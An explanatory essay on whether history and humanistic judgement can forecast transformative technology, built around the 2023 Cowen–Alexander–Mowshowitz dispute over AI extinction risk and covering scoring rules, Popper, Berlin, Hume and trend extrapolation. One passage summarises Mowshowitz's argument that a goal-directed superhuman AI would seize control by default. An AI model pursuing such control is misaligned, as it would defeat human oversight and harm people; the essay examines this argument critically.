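# Historical and humanistic reasoning in forecasting transformative technology

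## The dispute and its terms

Forecasters of transformative technology try to estimate whether, when and with what effects an invention will change economy and society on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The steam engine, unlike the fax machine, was transformative in this sense. Most of the current argument concerns advanced artificial intelligence, and much of it is about forecasting methods. People disagree about whether they can learn much from past events about a technology that does not exist yet, and whether a deep knowledge of history and literature helps a person judge it.

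In March 2023, the George Mason University economist Tyler Cowen wrote on the blog Marginal Revolution that nobody at the start of printing or of the fossil fuel era had much idea of the changes to come. He concluded in the post, *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, that people who know this history should distrust every specific scenario for AI, including extinction. His critics replied that this history does not settle anything about AI. The blogger Scott Alexander objected in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that not knowing what will happen is no reason to expect safety. Zvi Mowshowitz added in *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* that an intelligence greater than our own is unlike any earlier tool.

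Cowen ended by urging his readers to go ahead with AI, and he told them that the longer a historical perspective they took, the more obvious this would be. One can read that as a report on what long study does to a person's judgement. One can also read it as a way of telling opponents that they haven't read enough to disagree. Three questions come out of the exchange:

1. Does a background in history and literature improve forecasts of transformative technology?
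2. When does such a background supply only prestige, meaning standing that makes people defer to someone without checking the claim at issue?
3. How should a forecaster weigh the details of a case against a long trend?

Moore's Law illustrates the difference between a macro trend and particular circumstances. A macro trend is a regularity across many actors and years that people expect to hold whatever individuals do. The number of transistors on a chip, for example, doubled at a steady pace for decades, whichever company was ahead. Particular circumstances include who ran the leading company, which design its engineers picked and whether a factory burned down. Someone could forecast the power of chips well while ignoring all of these circumstances, but would have to consider some of them to forecast which firm would sell the chips.

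### Who takes part

The dispute involves several professions with different ideas of evidence. AI researchers start from what current systems can do and whether more computing power and data will keep improving them. Economists look at productivity, wages and growth, and some refuse to forecast far ahead (Daron Acemoglu stopped his estimate of AI's effects at ten years). Historians of technology rely on close study of how one invention spread in its own setting. "Big historians", who look for patterns from the beginning of the universe to the present, give up that detail to trace very long-term trends. Philosophers of history ask whether the historical process stays constant enough to extrapolate from at all.

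Another group, the competitive forecasters, trusts accuracy scores. The best known are the superforecasters, who have a record of accuracy over short horizons. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a 2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute put superforecasters alongside experts on specific dangers.

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the disagreement over whether AI will transform society largely to beliefs about history and technological change. More technical knowledge therefore might not end the disagreement.

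The positions fall roughly into four groups. Cowen and people who think like him distrust detailed predictions in general because of history. Others find a growth curve in the same history and extend it, either towards an explosion of progress or towards a plateau. Mowshowitz holds that AI is new in the respect that matters, and argues from what such a system would be able to do. A stricter group gives little weight to any of these arguments until somebody produces a record of correct predictions. Few people hold any of these views in pure form. Cowen himself thinks AI is "very likely to overturn most of our apple carts", which, as Daily Nous' *Thinking about Life with AI* pointed out, is itself a bold prediction.

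### Reasoning from the past

Historical reasoning here means drawing conclusions about the future from past events, whether from one case, many cases or a long trend. Cowen does this when he uses people's failure to foresee the effects of printing to judge those who now claim to foresee the effects of AI.

Humanistic reasoning is harder to define. It is judgement formed by interpreting texts, motives and contexts, as people learn to do in history, literature and philosophy. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former trader who writes about rare events, argues for the value of literary culture in forecasting. The skill might be useful in reading an article by Waldemar Kaempffert on the miracles of the next fifty years, which *Popular Mechanics* ran in February 1950. One picture showed a waterproof living room that "the housewife of 2000" would clean with a hose. A reader trained on texts is more likely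 than an engineer to notice that the magazine changed the furniture but still assumed a housewife would clean it. Daily Nous concluded that social change is harder to foresee than technical change. A commenter there objected, with some justification, that the technical predictions were ridiculous too, since another picture showed dirty plastic dishes melting down the drain.

The remaining terms come from the psychology of forecasting. A reference class is the set of past cases with which a forecaster groups the present one. The base rate is the share of those cases in which the outcome occurred. If 40 out of 100 comparable teams never finished writing their textbook, the 100 teams are the reference class and the base rate of failure is 40%. A forecaster takes the outside view by starting from that record, and the inside view by starting from the details of the case at hand, such as the team,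 the chapters and the timetable.

In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman recounts assembling a team in the 1970s to write a school curriculum on judgement and decision making. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how much longer a finished draft would take, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished, and that he could think of none that had taken less than seven years or more than ten. He rated Kahneman's team slightly worse than average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later. By then the ministry had lost interest, and no school ever used the textbook.

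Fox is relevant to a dispute about historical learning because he already knew the history, yet his own estimate was in the same optimistic range as everyone else's until someone asked him the right question. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) describe how people tend to treat the problem in front of them as unique and neglect the statistics of the past when they judge their plans. People can therefore know many past cases and get nothing from them, so a fair test of question 1 would have to look at how people use what they know.

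Kahneman calls the accuracy of the seven-to-ten-year figure a fluke and treats a base rate as a starting point. For example, if you know only that a woman lives in New York City, you would guess that her height is the average for the city's women. If you then learn that her son is the starting center of his school basketball team, you would guess higher. The method works if the forecaster has chosen the reference class properly. Collins notes in *The outside view* that planners have applied the method to the Edinburgh Tram and London's Crossrail. A railway can be compared with other large building projects, but advanced AI has no such obvious reference class.

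People now use "outside view" to mean much more than this, as LessWrong's *Inside/Outside View* acknowledges. Someone who says "on the outside view, AI will be fine" may have counted cases or may just be expressing a general feeling about technology, so it is worth asking which cases they counted.

### How to score a forecast

A forecast that states a probability can be scored, usually with the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time.

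The score is informative mainly when averaged over many forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to each of ten events and eight of them happen. Her average is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16. If she had claimed certainty each time, the two misses would have scored a full point each, for a worse average of 0.20. If she had said 50% each time, her average would have been 0.25. Her best strategy was to state the probability she believed, and statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

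She was also well calibrated, meaning that events she gave an 80% chance happened 80% of the time. But a forecaster can be well calibrated without being informative, for example by giving heads a 50% chance on every toss of a fair coin. Brier scores also don't compare well across subjects. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, points out that weather forecasters may score better than people who forecast new social movements simply because their job is easier, since they have masses of data and frequent practice.

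Forecasts therefore need to be compared with a simple alternative on the same questions, such as extending the past trend or polling educated non-experts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who ran the best-known studies of expert political forecasts, used random guessing. He gave his experts a fixed set of possible answers to each question, so he knew how often a random guesser, or "dart-throwing chimp", would be right and could check whether the experts did better.

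### Decades ahead, and only once

All of this works for elections and quarterly growth figures. It mostly breaks down for the forecasts in dispute.

For the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser looked for the track record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead, but found little he could use. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by the year 2000, but it is unclear whether a chess computer would count, or a program that does well only on IQ tests. Another from the same year predicted that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without specifying how accurate they had to be to count as reliable. Some forecasts were easier to check, such as one from 1972 that put carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million by 2000. But even precise forecasts can be hard to score. When researchers tried to check a 1967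 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, they found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted from age 15.

Forecasts without probabilities are as hard to evaluate as vaguely worded ones. If half of a forecaster's predictions come true, the record is good if they claimed 50% confidence and terrible if they claimed 90%, but most of the old forecasters did not state their confidence. Some people still don't. Cowen, for example, calls extinction through AI "a distant possibility". Alexander, who put his own figure at 33%, asked whether that phrase meant 33%, 5 to 10%, or 1%. Alexander's figure may be badly wrong, but it can be scored, whereas Cowen's phrase is too vague to score.

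Tetlock's studies avoid most of these faults, but they are limited by how long forecasts take to come due. Most questions in his later project resolved within one to six months. In the earlier project he asked about horizons of up to 25 years, but only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due when he published in 2005, so "long-term" in his results usually means three to five years. The last forecasts from that project do not come due until 2026.

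Forecasts of events that can happen only once are even harder to score. Suppose one person gives a 3% chance that AI wipes out humanity by 2100 and another gives 0.4%. If it happens, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* raises the question of how to tell who was right if people are still around in 2100. The Brier scores would then be 0.0009 and 0.000016, both excellent. An observer who began by trusting the two forecasters equally should end up favouring the lower forecast by only about 50.7% to 49.3%. To reach odds of twenty to one, that observer would need to see more than a hundred independent worlds survive in a row.

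Even when forecasts differ widely, the outcome may do little to show which was better. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people from two camps. One camp put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the other at 0.12%, a ratio of more than 150 to 1. If no catastrophe occurred by then, an observer who had given the camps equal credence would still be only about 56% confident in the lower forecast.

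The institute tried to get around this by looking for questions that resolve by 2030 and bear on the distant question. The idea is sensible, and short-range scoring has been tried. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 169 participants in the 2022 tournament on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall, and both had underestimated progress in AI. Even if one group had clearly done better, that would not have shown whether skill at predicting next year's test results carries over to predicting the fate of civilization.

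A further problem with question 1 is that forecasters who read a lot of history might score better for other reasons, such as being older, more patient or better educated, or having more free time to spend on the questions. Muehlhauser found very few studies designed to tell such causes apart. A clean test would randomly assign some people to training in history, have them forecast alongside people without it, and then wait ten years or more for the first results.

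## Whether the past can support a forecast of something new

If the past has no bearing on an unprecedented technology, nobody needs to wait ten years for the results of such a trial. Philosophers of history argued about whether the past can guide predictions long before the current dispute over AI, and Cowen draws on them. In his 2023 post on Marginal Revolution, he said that people who argue themselves into fearing extinction should at some point let their "inner Hayekian (Popperian?)" pull them away. Friedrich Hayek was an economist who thought that no planner could gather the scattered knowledge a society depends on. Karl Popper, a philosopher of science, thought he had proved that nobody can predict the course of history.

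### Popper's proof

Popper set out the proof in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). "Historicism" was his word for the belief that societies develop according to laws, which science can discover and use to predict where they are heading. He had Marxism in mind above all. The core of the argument is short:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
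2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history.

Few people discussing technology will dispute that knowledge influences history, so the argument depends on Popper's claim that the growth of knowledge is unpredictable. He defended that claim on logical grounds. If we could work out today what scientists will discover in 2050, we would already know it, and it would not be a future discovery. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre later illustrated the point in *After Virtue* (1981) with a Stone Age man who predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. When his companion asks what a wheel is, the man has to describe one, and in doing so he invents it.

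According to Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*, Popper's claim that we can't predict future knowledge follows from his definition of it as knowledge we don't have yet. The article compares him to a professor who tells a class that they won't know some of the exam answers, because nobody can know the answers they don't know. The professor's reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. The article still gives a reason to expect surprises, which is that the past is full of discoveries nobody anticipated. This reason is sensible but awkward for Popper, because his premise then rests on extending a past pattern into the future, a mild form of the reasoning he was attacking.

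Forecasters of AI rarely need to know the content of a future idea. In the early twentieth century, some people predicted television without knowing how to build a set. Someone can similarly predict that a program will do a research mathematician's job without knowing how the program will work. Dates are harder to predict, because they depend on discoveries that nobody has made. But an insurer can estimate how many houses will burn next year without knowing which ones, and a forecaster can try to use how fast a field solved past problems to estimate how soon it will solve another. The estimate may be poor, but Popper's proof doesn't show that making one is impossible.

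Popper claimed less than people often attribute to him. He wrote in the same preface that his argument still allows predictions that certain developments will follow under certain conditions, as economists make. It rules out predictions of history only to the extent that new knowledge affects the outcome. It is therefore most damaging to forecasts of long-run effects, because what people do with a powerful AI will depend on what they learn after they have it, including how to defend themselves against it. The objection applies equally to Cowen's expectation that the good will considerably outweigh the bad and to Mowshowitz's expectation of disaster. Extinction differs from most bad outcomes in that a new discovery might prevent it, but nobody would be left to discover a remedy afterwards.

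Popper had another argument, which doesn't depend on knowledge. In his book, as quoted by the blog Farnam Street, he calls human society "a unique historical process". We can state a law about ceramic cups that fall on the floor because people have dropped many cups, but history has run only once. Popper accepted that history contains trends, but a trend can last for centuries and then change within a decade. On this view, we can still form reasonable expectations, such as that Y is somewhat likely if X happens, as long as we don't treat them as laws.

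How far history repeats itself also depends on the period. Although the American Marxist George Novack was on the opposite side of the argument from Popper, he describes early farming societies in *Understanding History* as highly repetitive and says that change became the rule only with capitalism. If he is right, a farmer in 1200 could forecast his grandchildren's working lives quite well by assuming they would resemble his own. A modern forecaster who wants to learn from periods of rapid change has only a few centuries of evidence, mostly from societies that were in close contact with each other.

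### Laws and single events

Carl Hempel, a philosopher of science, was much more hopeful about historical knowledge. In *The Function of General Laws in History* (1942), he argued that historians explain events the same way physicists do. Suppose a car is left outside on a freezing night with its radiator full of water and the cap screwed tight, and by morning the radiator has cracked. We explain the crack by deducing it from the conditions (the water, the cap, the temperature) and general laws about how water expands when it freezes and how much pressure the metal can bear.

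For Hempel, explanation and prediction have the same structure and differ mainly in whether the event has happened yet. Anyone who had known the conditions and the laws beforehand could have predicted the event. He admitted that historians rarely state their laws, and he called most of their explanations sketches that needed filling in. But if a historian says that printing spread quickly because cities competed for trade, she is relying on some regularity about competing cities. We ought to be able to learn something about the next invention from that regularity too.

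People often cite Wilhelm Windelband against this view. In an 1894 lecture, the German philosopher distinguished the search for general laws, which he called nomothetic, from the description of particular things, which he called idiographic. Physics is mostly nomothetic and history mostly idiographic. However, Windelband was distinguishing aims, and he thought the same object could be studied in both ways. A biographer of Napoleon wants to know what was peculiar to Napoleon. This doesn't mean that Napoleon had nothing in common with other generals, or that studying him would be useless for forecasting the next general's behaviour.

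William Dray, a Canadian philosopher, raised a more serious problem in *Laws and Explanation in History* (1957). Historians say that Louis XIV died unpopular because he followed policies that harmed France. The law behind this might be that rulers who harm their countries become unpopular. But some don't, so the law is false. We can repair it by adding conditions about expensive wars, persecuted minorities and an idle court. If we keep adding conditions until there are no exceptions, we end up with a law about rulers exactly like Louis XIV in countries exactly like his France. That law is true, but we can't apply it to any other king.

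This is a problem for Hempel's deductions, but less of one for forecasters, who don't need laws without exceptions. "Rulers who lose expensive wars usually become less popular" could support a 70% forecast. But forecasters face another form of Dray's difficulty. A loose description of the past cases gives a forecaster many of them, but they may not resemble the present one, and a tight description may leave her with none. This happens quickly with advanced AI, where "inventions" is a very large class but "machines that outperform people at all intellectual work" has no past examples.

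Dray himself thought that historians often explain actions by reconstructing the reasons for them. We understand why a minister signed a treaty once we see what he wanted, what he believed, and why signing made sense to him. The same method can help with forecasting. Somebody who knows what the head of an AI company wants and fears may predict quite well how she will respond to a competitor's new product. The method is much less useful for forecasting 2075, because we don't know who will be making the decisions then.

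### Berlin's sense of what fits

Isaiah Berlin, a historian of ideas at Oxford, described what historians know if they don't know laws. In *The Concept of Scientific History* (1960), he considered the suggestion that somebody wrote *Hamlet* at the court of Genghis Khan. We would reject this without checking the archives, because we would think that whoever suggested it had no idea what *Hamlet* was or what a Mongol court was like. We would rely on a sense of what goes with what, which we have built up from many details and could never write out in full. We wouldn't need to deduce the answer from a law about courts and tragedies.

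Berlin thought successful statesmen had a similar gift. In his talk *Political Judgement* (1957), he described people such as Bismarck, who could take in many shifting, overlapping facts and see what would work in that particular situation. He compared this to practical skill. A good driver doesn't calculate the forces on the car, and a theory of mechanics wouldn't make a bad driver good. Berlin insisted there was nothing mystical about this kind of judgement, which comes from experience and can be wrong.

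This is a convincing description of how good historians think, and the best case in this literature for a humanistic education. A reader who notices the housewife in the *Popular Mechanics* picture is using this kind of sense. But it has a serious weakness as a method for forecasting transformative technology. Berlin's historian rejects the idea that *Hamlet* was written in Mongolia because she knows both Elizabethan England and the Mongols, whereas nobody knows the society of 2075. The sense of what fits that catches anachronisms can therefore also reject real novelty. Someone with a superb feel for 1900 might have dismissed as absurd a true description of 2000, with women running large companies and strangers confiding in each other through pocket telephones.

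Berlin's examples don't show how reliable the sense is, either, because he picked statesmen who had succeeded. To find out whether their judgement was good or lucky, we would also need to look at statesmen who had an equally strong feeling for the situation and were ruined by it.

### Radical agnosticism

Cowen calls his own position "radical agnosticism". He presents it as the mood of a person who has read a lot of history rather than as a proof, but the text contains an argument, which goes roughly like this:

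1. Most living Americans have never experienced truly radical technological change.
2. When fire, printing and fossil fuels were new, nobody foresaw their long-run effects.
3. AI is a change of the same kind.
4. So nobody can foresee AI's effects beyond the short term, and every specific scenario is unlikely.
5. Extinction through AI is a specific scenario, and therefore unlikely.
6. The period of stability is ending anyway, so nobody can choose to keep it.
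7. AI offers immense benefits, and if America waits, it may get a Chinese version instead.
8. So America should "take the plunge".

Whether Cowen is right that no one foresaw the effects of earlier inventions depends on how much detail a forecast needs. Mowshowitz agrees that nobody could have predicted the particulars of human history from the discovery of fire. But he thinks someone could reasonably have predicted that humans would multiply, harness more of nature and destroy much of what other animals depend on. He points to the myth of Prometheus, in which the gods forbid humans fire because it would let humans displace them. People told this myth long after fire was in use, so it isn't evidence of a forecast. Still, Cowen's post doesn't survey what people expected from printing or coal, so his claim that no one foresaw their effects is an impression of the historical record.

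Mowshowitz mainly objects to treating extinction as a specific scenario. It could happen in many ways, just as many illnesses can cause death, and we can worry about it without knowing which way it would happen. He argues that if people build something much more intelligent and much faster than themselves that can copy itself, and that somebody will give a goal, it will take control of the future by default, because control will help it achieve whatever goal it has. He thinks most of the resulting futures would be terrible by human standards and that a good outcome would require something to go unexpectedly right.

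That answers the charge of excessive detail only in part. Mowshowitz's conclusion still depends on four things: that people will build such a system, that it will pursue goals, that it will be able to take control, and that people won't find a way to give it suitable goals first. As an illustration, if each had an 80% chance, given the ones before it, the conclusion would have a chance of about 41% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), which would be terrifying. If each had a 50% chance, the result would be about 6%. Cowen therefore has a point when he complains about long arguments built from unfamiliar concepts, but the right response is to examine the steps, which he declines to do.

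He also gives a psychological reason for distrust. Destruction is easier to describe than a coherent future, so he thinks that people who keep talking about the future from a blank slate will become more and more pessimistic. This is plausible, but it would only justify lowering one's estimate somewhat, and it can't show that the estimate should be near zero.

Cowen's argument that we should "take the plunge" has a different problem. It relies on his predictions that the benefits will be immense, that AI could extend American dominance, and that countries won't cooperate to slow it down. All of these are medium-term forecasts, which he has just said nobody is good at making. If we take his agnosticism seriously, we have to apply it to the benefits as well.

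*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that a person who dismisses AI risk is either confident that the risk is negligible or willing to ignore it even though it isn't. An agnostic can't claim to be confident, so Cowen has to show that going ahead is the better gamble. He tries to do this by arguing that stability is ending anyway. He imagines someone asking whether he would board a plane if he were radically uncertain that it could land, and answers that we are leaving the ground whatever we do. Mowshowitz replies that if we have to fly eventually, we should work on building a safer plane. Cowen does support research on making AI safe, and has funded some of it, so on this point they differ mostly about whether there is time to delay.

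### How ignorance produces any number you like

Alexander's charge that Cowen commits a "safe uncertainty fallacy" is slightly unfair, since Cowen also argues from competition with China. Aschenbrenner's *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* reports that Cowen complained that the replies by Alexander and Mowshowitz omitted this argument and lacked historical analysis. But Alexander's criticism does apply to the claim that extinction is unlikely because every scenario is unlikely.

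On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander imagined astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth, and applied three versions of Tyler Cowen's reasoning about AI risk to it. One possibility is that Cowen means things very rarely kill humanity, so we need strong evidence before we expect it. But there are no past starship arrivals from which to estimate the risk. With AI, the estimate depends on which past cases people choose. One person can set the risk near 0% because a hundred major inventions have not caused human extinction, and another can set it near 100% because about a dozen human ancestors were each wiped out by a cleverer successor. Another possibility is that Cowen means we can disregard a danger until someone proves it. Alexander compares this to early statements that there was "no evidence" of the new coronavirus spreading between people, which many took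 as evidence that it didn't.

The remaining version, which is the closest to Cowen's words, can't be right because it makes the risk depend on how many possibilities we can list. In this version, the chance that the aliens kill everyone is 1% because that is only one of a hundred things they might do, along with trading, studying us, converting us and flying on to Venus. Listing another hundred peaceful possibilities would halve the estimate without changing what the aliens intend.

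The mistake comes from a rule called the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to every possibility when we know nothing that favours one over another. It works for dice, whose faces are alike. For AI, the answer depends on how we divide up the outcomes:

| Outcomes on the list | Chance of each | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity survives; humanity dies out | 1/2 | 50% |
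| AI disappoints; AI makes most people richer; AI props up a dictatorship; humanity dies out | 1/4 | 25% |
| Humanity survives; dies of an engineered disease; dies in a war fought by machines; dies because machines take the land and food | 1/4 | 75% |

All three lists treat their entries as equally likely, and we learned nothing about AI in moving from one list to the next. An optimist can make good outcomes seem more probable by dividing them more finely, and a pessimist can do the same with bad ones. The economist John Maynard Keynes discussed this problem in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). In his example, someone who has no idea which country a man lives in gets contradictory answers depending on whether they count the British Isles as one place or two.

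When we forecast a date by treating every possibility as equally likely, the answer depends on how we describe the possibilities, even though the method is meant to avoid assumptions. Suppose we know only that a project will take between 10 and 100 years. If every length of time in that range is equally likely, the chance that it finishes within 20 years is 10/90, or about 11%. But we could express the same range as a rate of progress, between 1% and 10% of the project a year. Finishing within 20 years requires a rate of at least 5%, so if every rate is equally likely, the chance is 5/9, or about 56%, which is five times the first answer.

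Alexander's rule has the same problem. He says that if we are totally uncertain about a statement, we should give it 50%, and he uses the example "bloxors are greeblic", where both "bloxors" and "greeblic" are meaningless words. Suppose we then learn that every bloxor is exactly one of greeblic, frandic or molent. We still know nothing about the three words, so the rule gives each possibility 50%. These add up to 150%, but the total can't exceed 100%, so at least one of them must be wrong.

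Alexander's more useful point is that anyone who departs from 50% has to give a reason, though the same should apply to anyone who chooses 50%. Ignorance alone can't justify Cowen's "distant possibility" or an estimate of 33%. Alexander says he has thought about the question a lot, so he presumably has reasons, but his reply to Cowen doesn't give them.

### The people who saw it coming

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, gave a reply that was harder for Cowen to dismiss as ahistorical, because it compared AI with nuclear weapons. He agreed with Cowen about the upheaval, about China and about giving little weight to any specific scenario. But false alarms during the Cold War nearly started a nuclear war by accident, and he thought human-level AI would be a more powerful weapon that its builders didn't yet know how to control. This reason for alarm doesn't depend on a long argument.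 He put the chance of an existential catastrophe within twenty years at about 5%, much lower than Alexander did.

Aschenbrenner also challenged Cowen's record. About a year earlier, the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky had suggested that human-level AI might come soon, and Cowen had answered that such forecasts made his head hurt. Progress was then faster than Cowen had expected. According to Aschenbrenner, the people who had predicted it were often building the systems themselves, and they were now worried. Several people behind OpenAI's earlier language model GPT-3 had left to found Anthropic because they thought OpenAI was doing too little about safety.

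This is good evidence that people can foresee some things about AI, but weaker evidence about extinction. Someone could easily be good at predicting that a larger model will perform better and bad at predicting whether people will keep control of it. Aschenbrenner also names people who were both right and worried. To see whether people who foresee progress also tend to worry, we would need a list of everyone who expected rapid progress, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who has predicted since the 1990s that human-level AI will arrive by 2029 and remains an optimist. The list would also need to include those who expected rapid progress in earlier decades and were wrong.

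### Hume

Cowen's agnosticism seems more convincing as a version of David Hume's empiricism than as a calculation about scenarios. Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, held that we learn what causes what only from experience. We know that fire burns, for example, only because we have seen or felt it. He also wrote a long history of England, in which outcomes that seem planned turn out to depend on laws, customs, money and accident. In his essay *Of Commerce*, he warned against overly subtle arguments about practical affairs, because something is sure to happen that upsets a long chain of expected consequences.

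Nobody has experience of a machine far more intelligent than people. A follower of Hume would therefore distrust anybody who claims to know from first principles how it will behave, and would pay much more attention to tests of existing systems. This is a reasonable way to read Cowen's impatience with arguments from eleven-year-old blog posts, and it doesn't depend on counting scenarios.

If we should be less sure of everything, a person who puts the risk of catastrophe at 90% should lower that estimate and a person who puts it at 0.1% should probably raise it, so the argument doesn't favour the optimists. It's hard to be very unsure about the future and also hold a tiny probability. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that, in five years, good evidence will lead you to put the risk at 5%. Then your estimate today has to be at least 0.5% (0.10 × 0.05), even if you expect the risk to be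 zero in every other case.

Hume also raises a problem for Cowen's own use of history. Hume argued that we cannot prove by logic that the future will resemble the past, and that we expect it to out of habit. Cowen notes that going ahead with fire and printing was good on balance. A strict follower of Hume would treat these cases as evidence about fire and printing, and would want to know how closely AI resembles them before taking any reassurance about AI from them.

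### What the agnostics say now

Others have since reached a similar agnosticism because published forecasts vary so widely. In The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz says that AI predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless". One group of forecasters gave a 30.5% chance of an AI catastrophe killing most of humanity by 2200, while another study put the chance of extinction through AI by the end of this century at 0.38%. These estimates are for different outcomes and for dates a century apart, but the gap between them is still worryingly large. Yet Véliz also thinks the lower figures are probably closer to the truth, which would be hard to judge if we were really clueless.

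Cowen is still agnostic, but he has become more worried about society, if not about extinction. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a July talk at Google DeepMind, Cowen (2026) said that people should be "broadly agnostic" about changes this large and added, "If you're agnostic, you ought to be worried." He was talking about politics and the loss of comfortable professional careers, but this is still the opposite of the lesson many readers took from his 2023 post, and close to what his critics had been telling him. His examples also changed, from fire and printing in 2023, which he thought had turned out well, to rebuilding cities and institutions in 2026, which he said had gone well many times and badly many times.

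He still expects strong AI to be good on balance, and he makes specific forecasts. In the same talk, he supposed that two-thirds of London's well-paid "people who follow the rules" would be "toast" within 20 to 25 years. He also argued that AI would take longer than a year or two to absorb, noting that the United States took 40 years to distribute electricity well. In August 2026, Cowen answered "Not much" to the question of what could stop or significantly slow AI, and pointed out that internet companies kept growing after the dot-com crash. He may well be right, but his use of electricity and dot-com companies to forecast the next twenty years implies that he thinks the past can support a forecast of something new.

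Cowen also has not accepted the recent calls for restraint. The Italian newspaper article *Dietro gli allarmi apocalittici di Amodei, Altman & co c'è la sfida*, published in Domani, quotes him as calling the slowdown proposed by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, a momentary and apparent pause before further acceleration. It also identifies Cowen as one of Anthropic's economic advisers.

Cowen has proposed a test of whether people who worry about an AI catastrophe believe what they say. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), he tells them to spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options, which pay out if share prices fall below a set level. The journalist Tom Chivers had objected that he expects AI to boost the economy enormously, with some risk that it kills everyone, and that betting against the market makes no sense in either case. Cowen replied that many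 disasters would pass through a stage of panic, when holders could cash in their options well before the end. Since few of the worried people buy the options, he suspects that deep down they don't think it will be so bad.

Whether people who fear a disaster should buy options that pay out in a market crash depends on how they expect the disaster to unfold. Suppose an investor gives an 85% chance to a boom, 10% to sudden extinction and 5% to a slow disaster with a market crash on the way. The options pay only in the slow disaster, so she should buy them only if they are cheap for a 5% chance of a payout. She can decline and still believe in a 10% risk of extinction. Cowen's reply assumes that slow disasters are common, which is a claim about specific scenarios of the sort he used to say nobody could foresee.

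A few weeks later, the journalist Matthew Yglesias made a simpler point in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (2026). He recalls that the financial advice he has had from people worried about AI was mostly to bet on it, for instance by buying shares in the chip maker Nvidia. They expect AI to become enormously powerful, which is the part of their view that matters to an investor. Someone who thinks AI is a bubble would bet the other way. Yglesias finds it a little embarrassing for the worriers that their view isn't easier to tell apart from optimism. This similarity is also a reason not to expect stock prices to show who is right about the risk of extinction.

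## Extending long-run trends

The most direct way to forecast from the past is to find something that has grown steadily and assume it will keep growing in the same way. For example, in 1904 the American historian Henry Adams estimated that the power people got from the world's coal had doubled about every ten years since 1840, and he took this as a sign of a general "Law of Acceleration" in technology. Five years later he extended the law to human thought. Fisher and Severini report that he concluded progress would come to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

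Anyone who turns a macro trend into a forecast goes through roughly the same steps:

1. Choose a quantity to stand for the thing of interest. Adams wanted to know about human power over nature, and people had kept records of coal.
2. Choose a time window. He started in 1840, when steam power was spreading fast.
3. Choose a type of curve, such as one that doubles at regular intervals.
4. Fit the curve, which means finding the version of it that passes closest to the data.
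5. Extend it past the last data point, on the assumption that whatever drove the growth will go on driving it.

A computer can do step 4, but the other steps take judgement, and Adams's was poor. If the doubling had continued, people would have got about 4,000 times as much power from coal in 2020 as in 1900. In fact they mined roughly ten times as much coal, and better engines could make up only a small part of the difference.

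Adams had no data on thought to fit, so he supposed that each phase of history lasts the square root of the length of the one before. If a mechanical phase ran for 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, then an electrical phase would last about 17 years and the next about 4, which would bring thought to its limit in 1921. If the mechanical phase ran until 2000 instead, the limit would come in about 2025. But these dates depend on his having counted in years. Counted in months, the 300-year mechanical phase lasts 3,600, so the electrical phase lasts 60 months, or 5 years. Counted in centuries, the mechanical phase lasts 3, so the electrical phase lasts about 173 years and thought reaches its limit after 2200.

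### Three curves

Most forecasts of this kind use one of three curves. An exponential curve describes something that grows by a fixed percentage each year, so that dy/dt = a·y and y = y0·e^(at), where y0 is the starting amount and a is the annual growth rate. The amount doubles every 0.693/a years, or about every 35 years at 2% growth, however large it has become.

An S-curve, or logistic curve, has a ceiling K, and growth slows as the quantity y approaches it: dy/dt = a·y·(1 − y/K). The solution is y = K/(1 + e^(−a(t − m))), where m is the midpoint, when growth is fastest. Long before the midpoint, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, so we can drop the 1, which leaves the exponential curve y ≈ K·e^(a(t − m)). A low ceiling with an early midpoint can then give nearly the same figures as a high ceiling with a late one, so we can't use early data to work out where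 growth will stop.

Suppose a new app has a million users and the number is doubling every year. The table compares endless doubling with two S-curves that start at the same pace.

| Millions of users | Start | Year 3 | Year 5 | Year 7 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | 1 | 8.0 | 32 | 128 | 1,024 |
| Ceiling of 1,000 million | 1 | 7.9 | 31 | 114 | 506 |
| Ceiling of 100 million | 1 | 7.5 | 24 | 56 | 91 |

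After three years, the forecasts differ by less than the likely error in counting users. After ten, the highest is eleven times the lowest.

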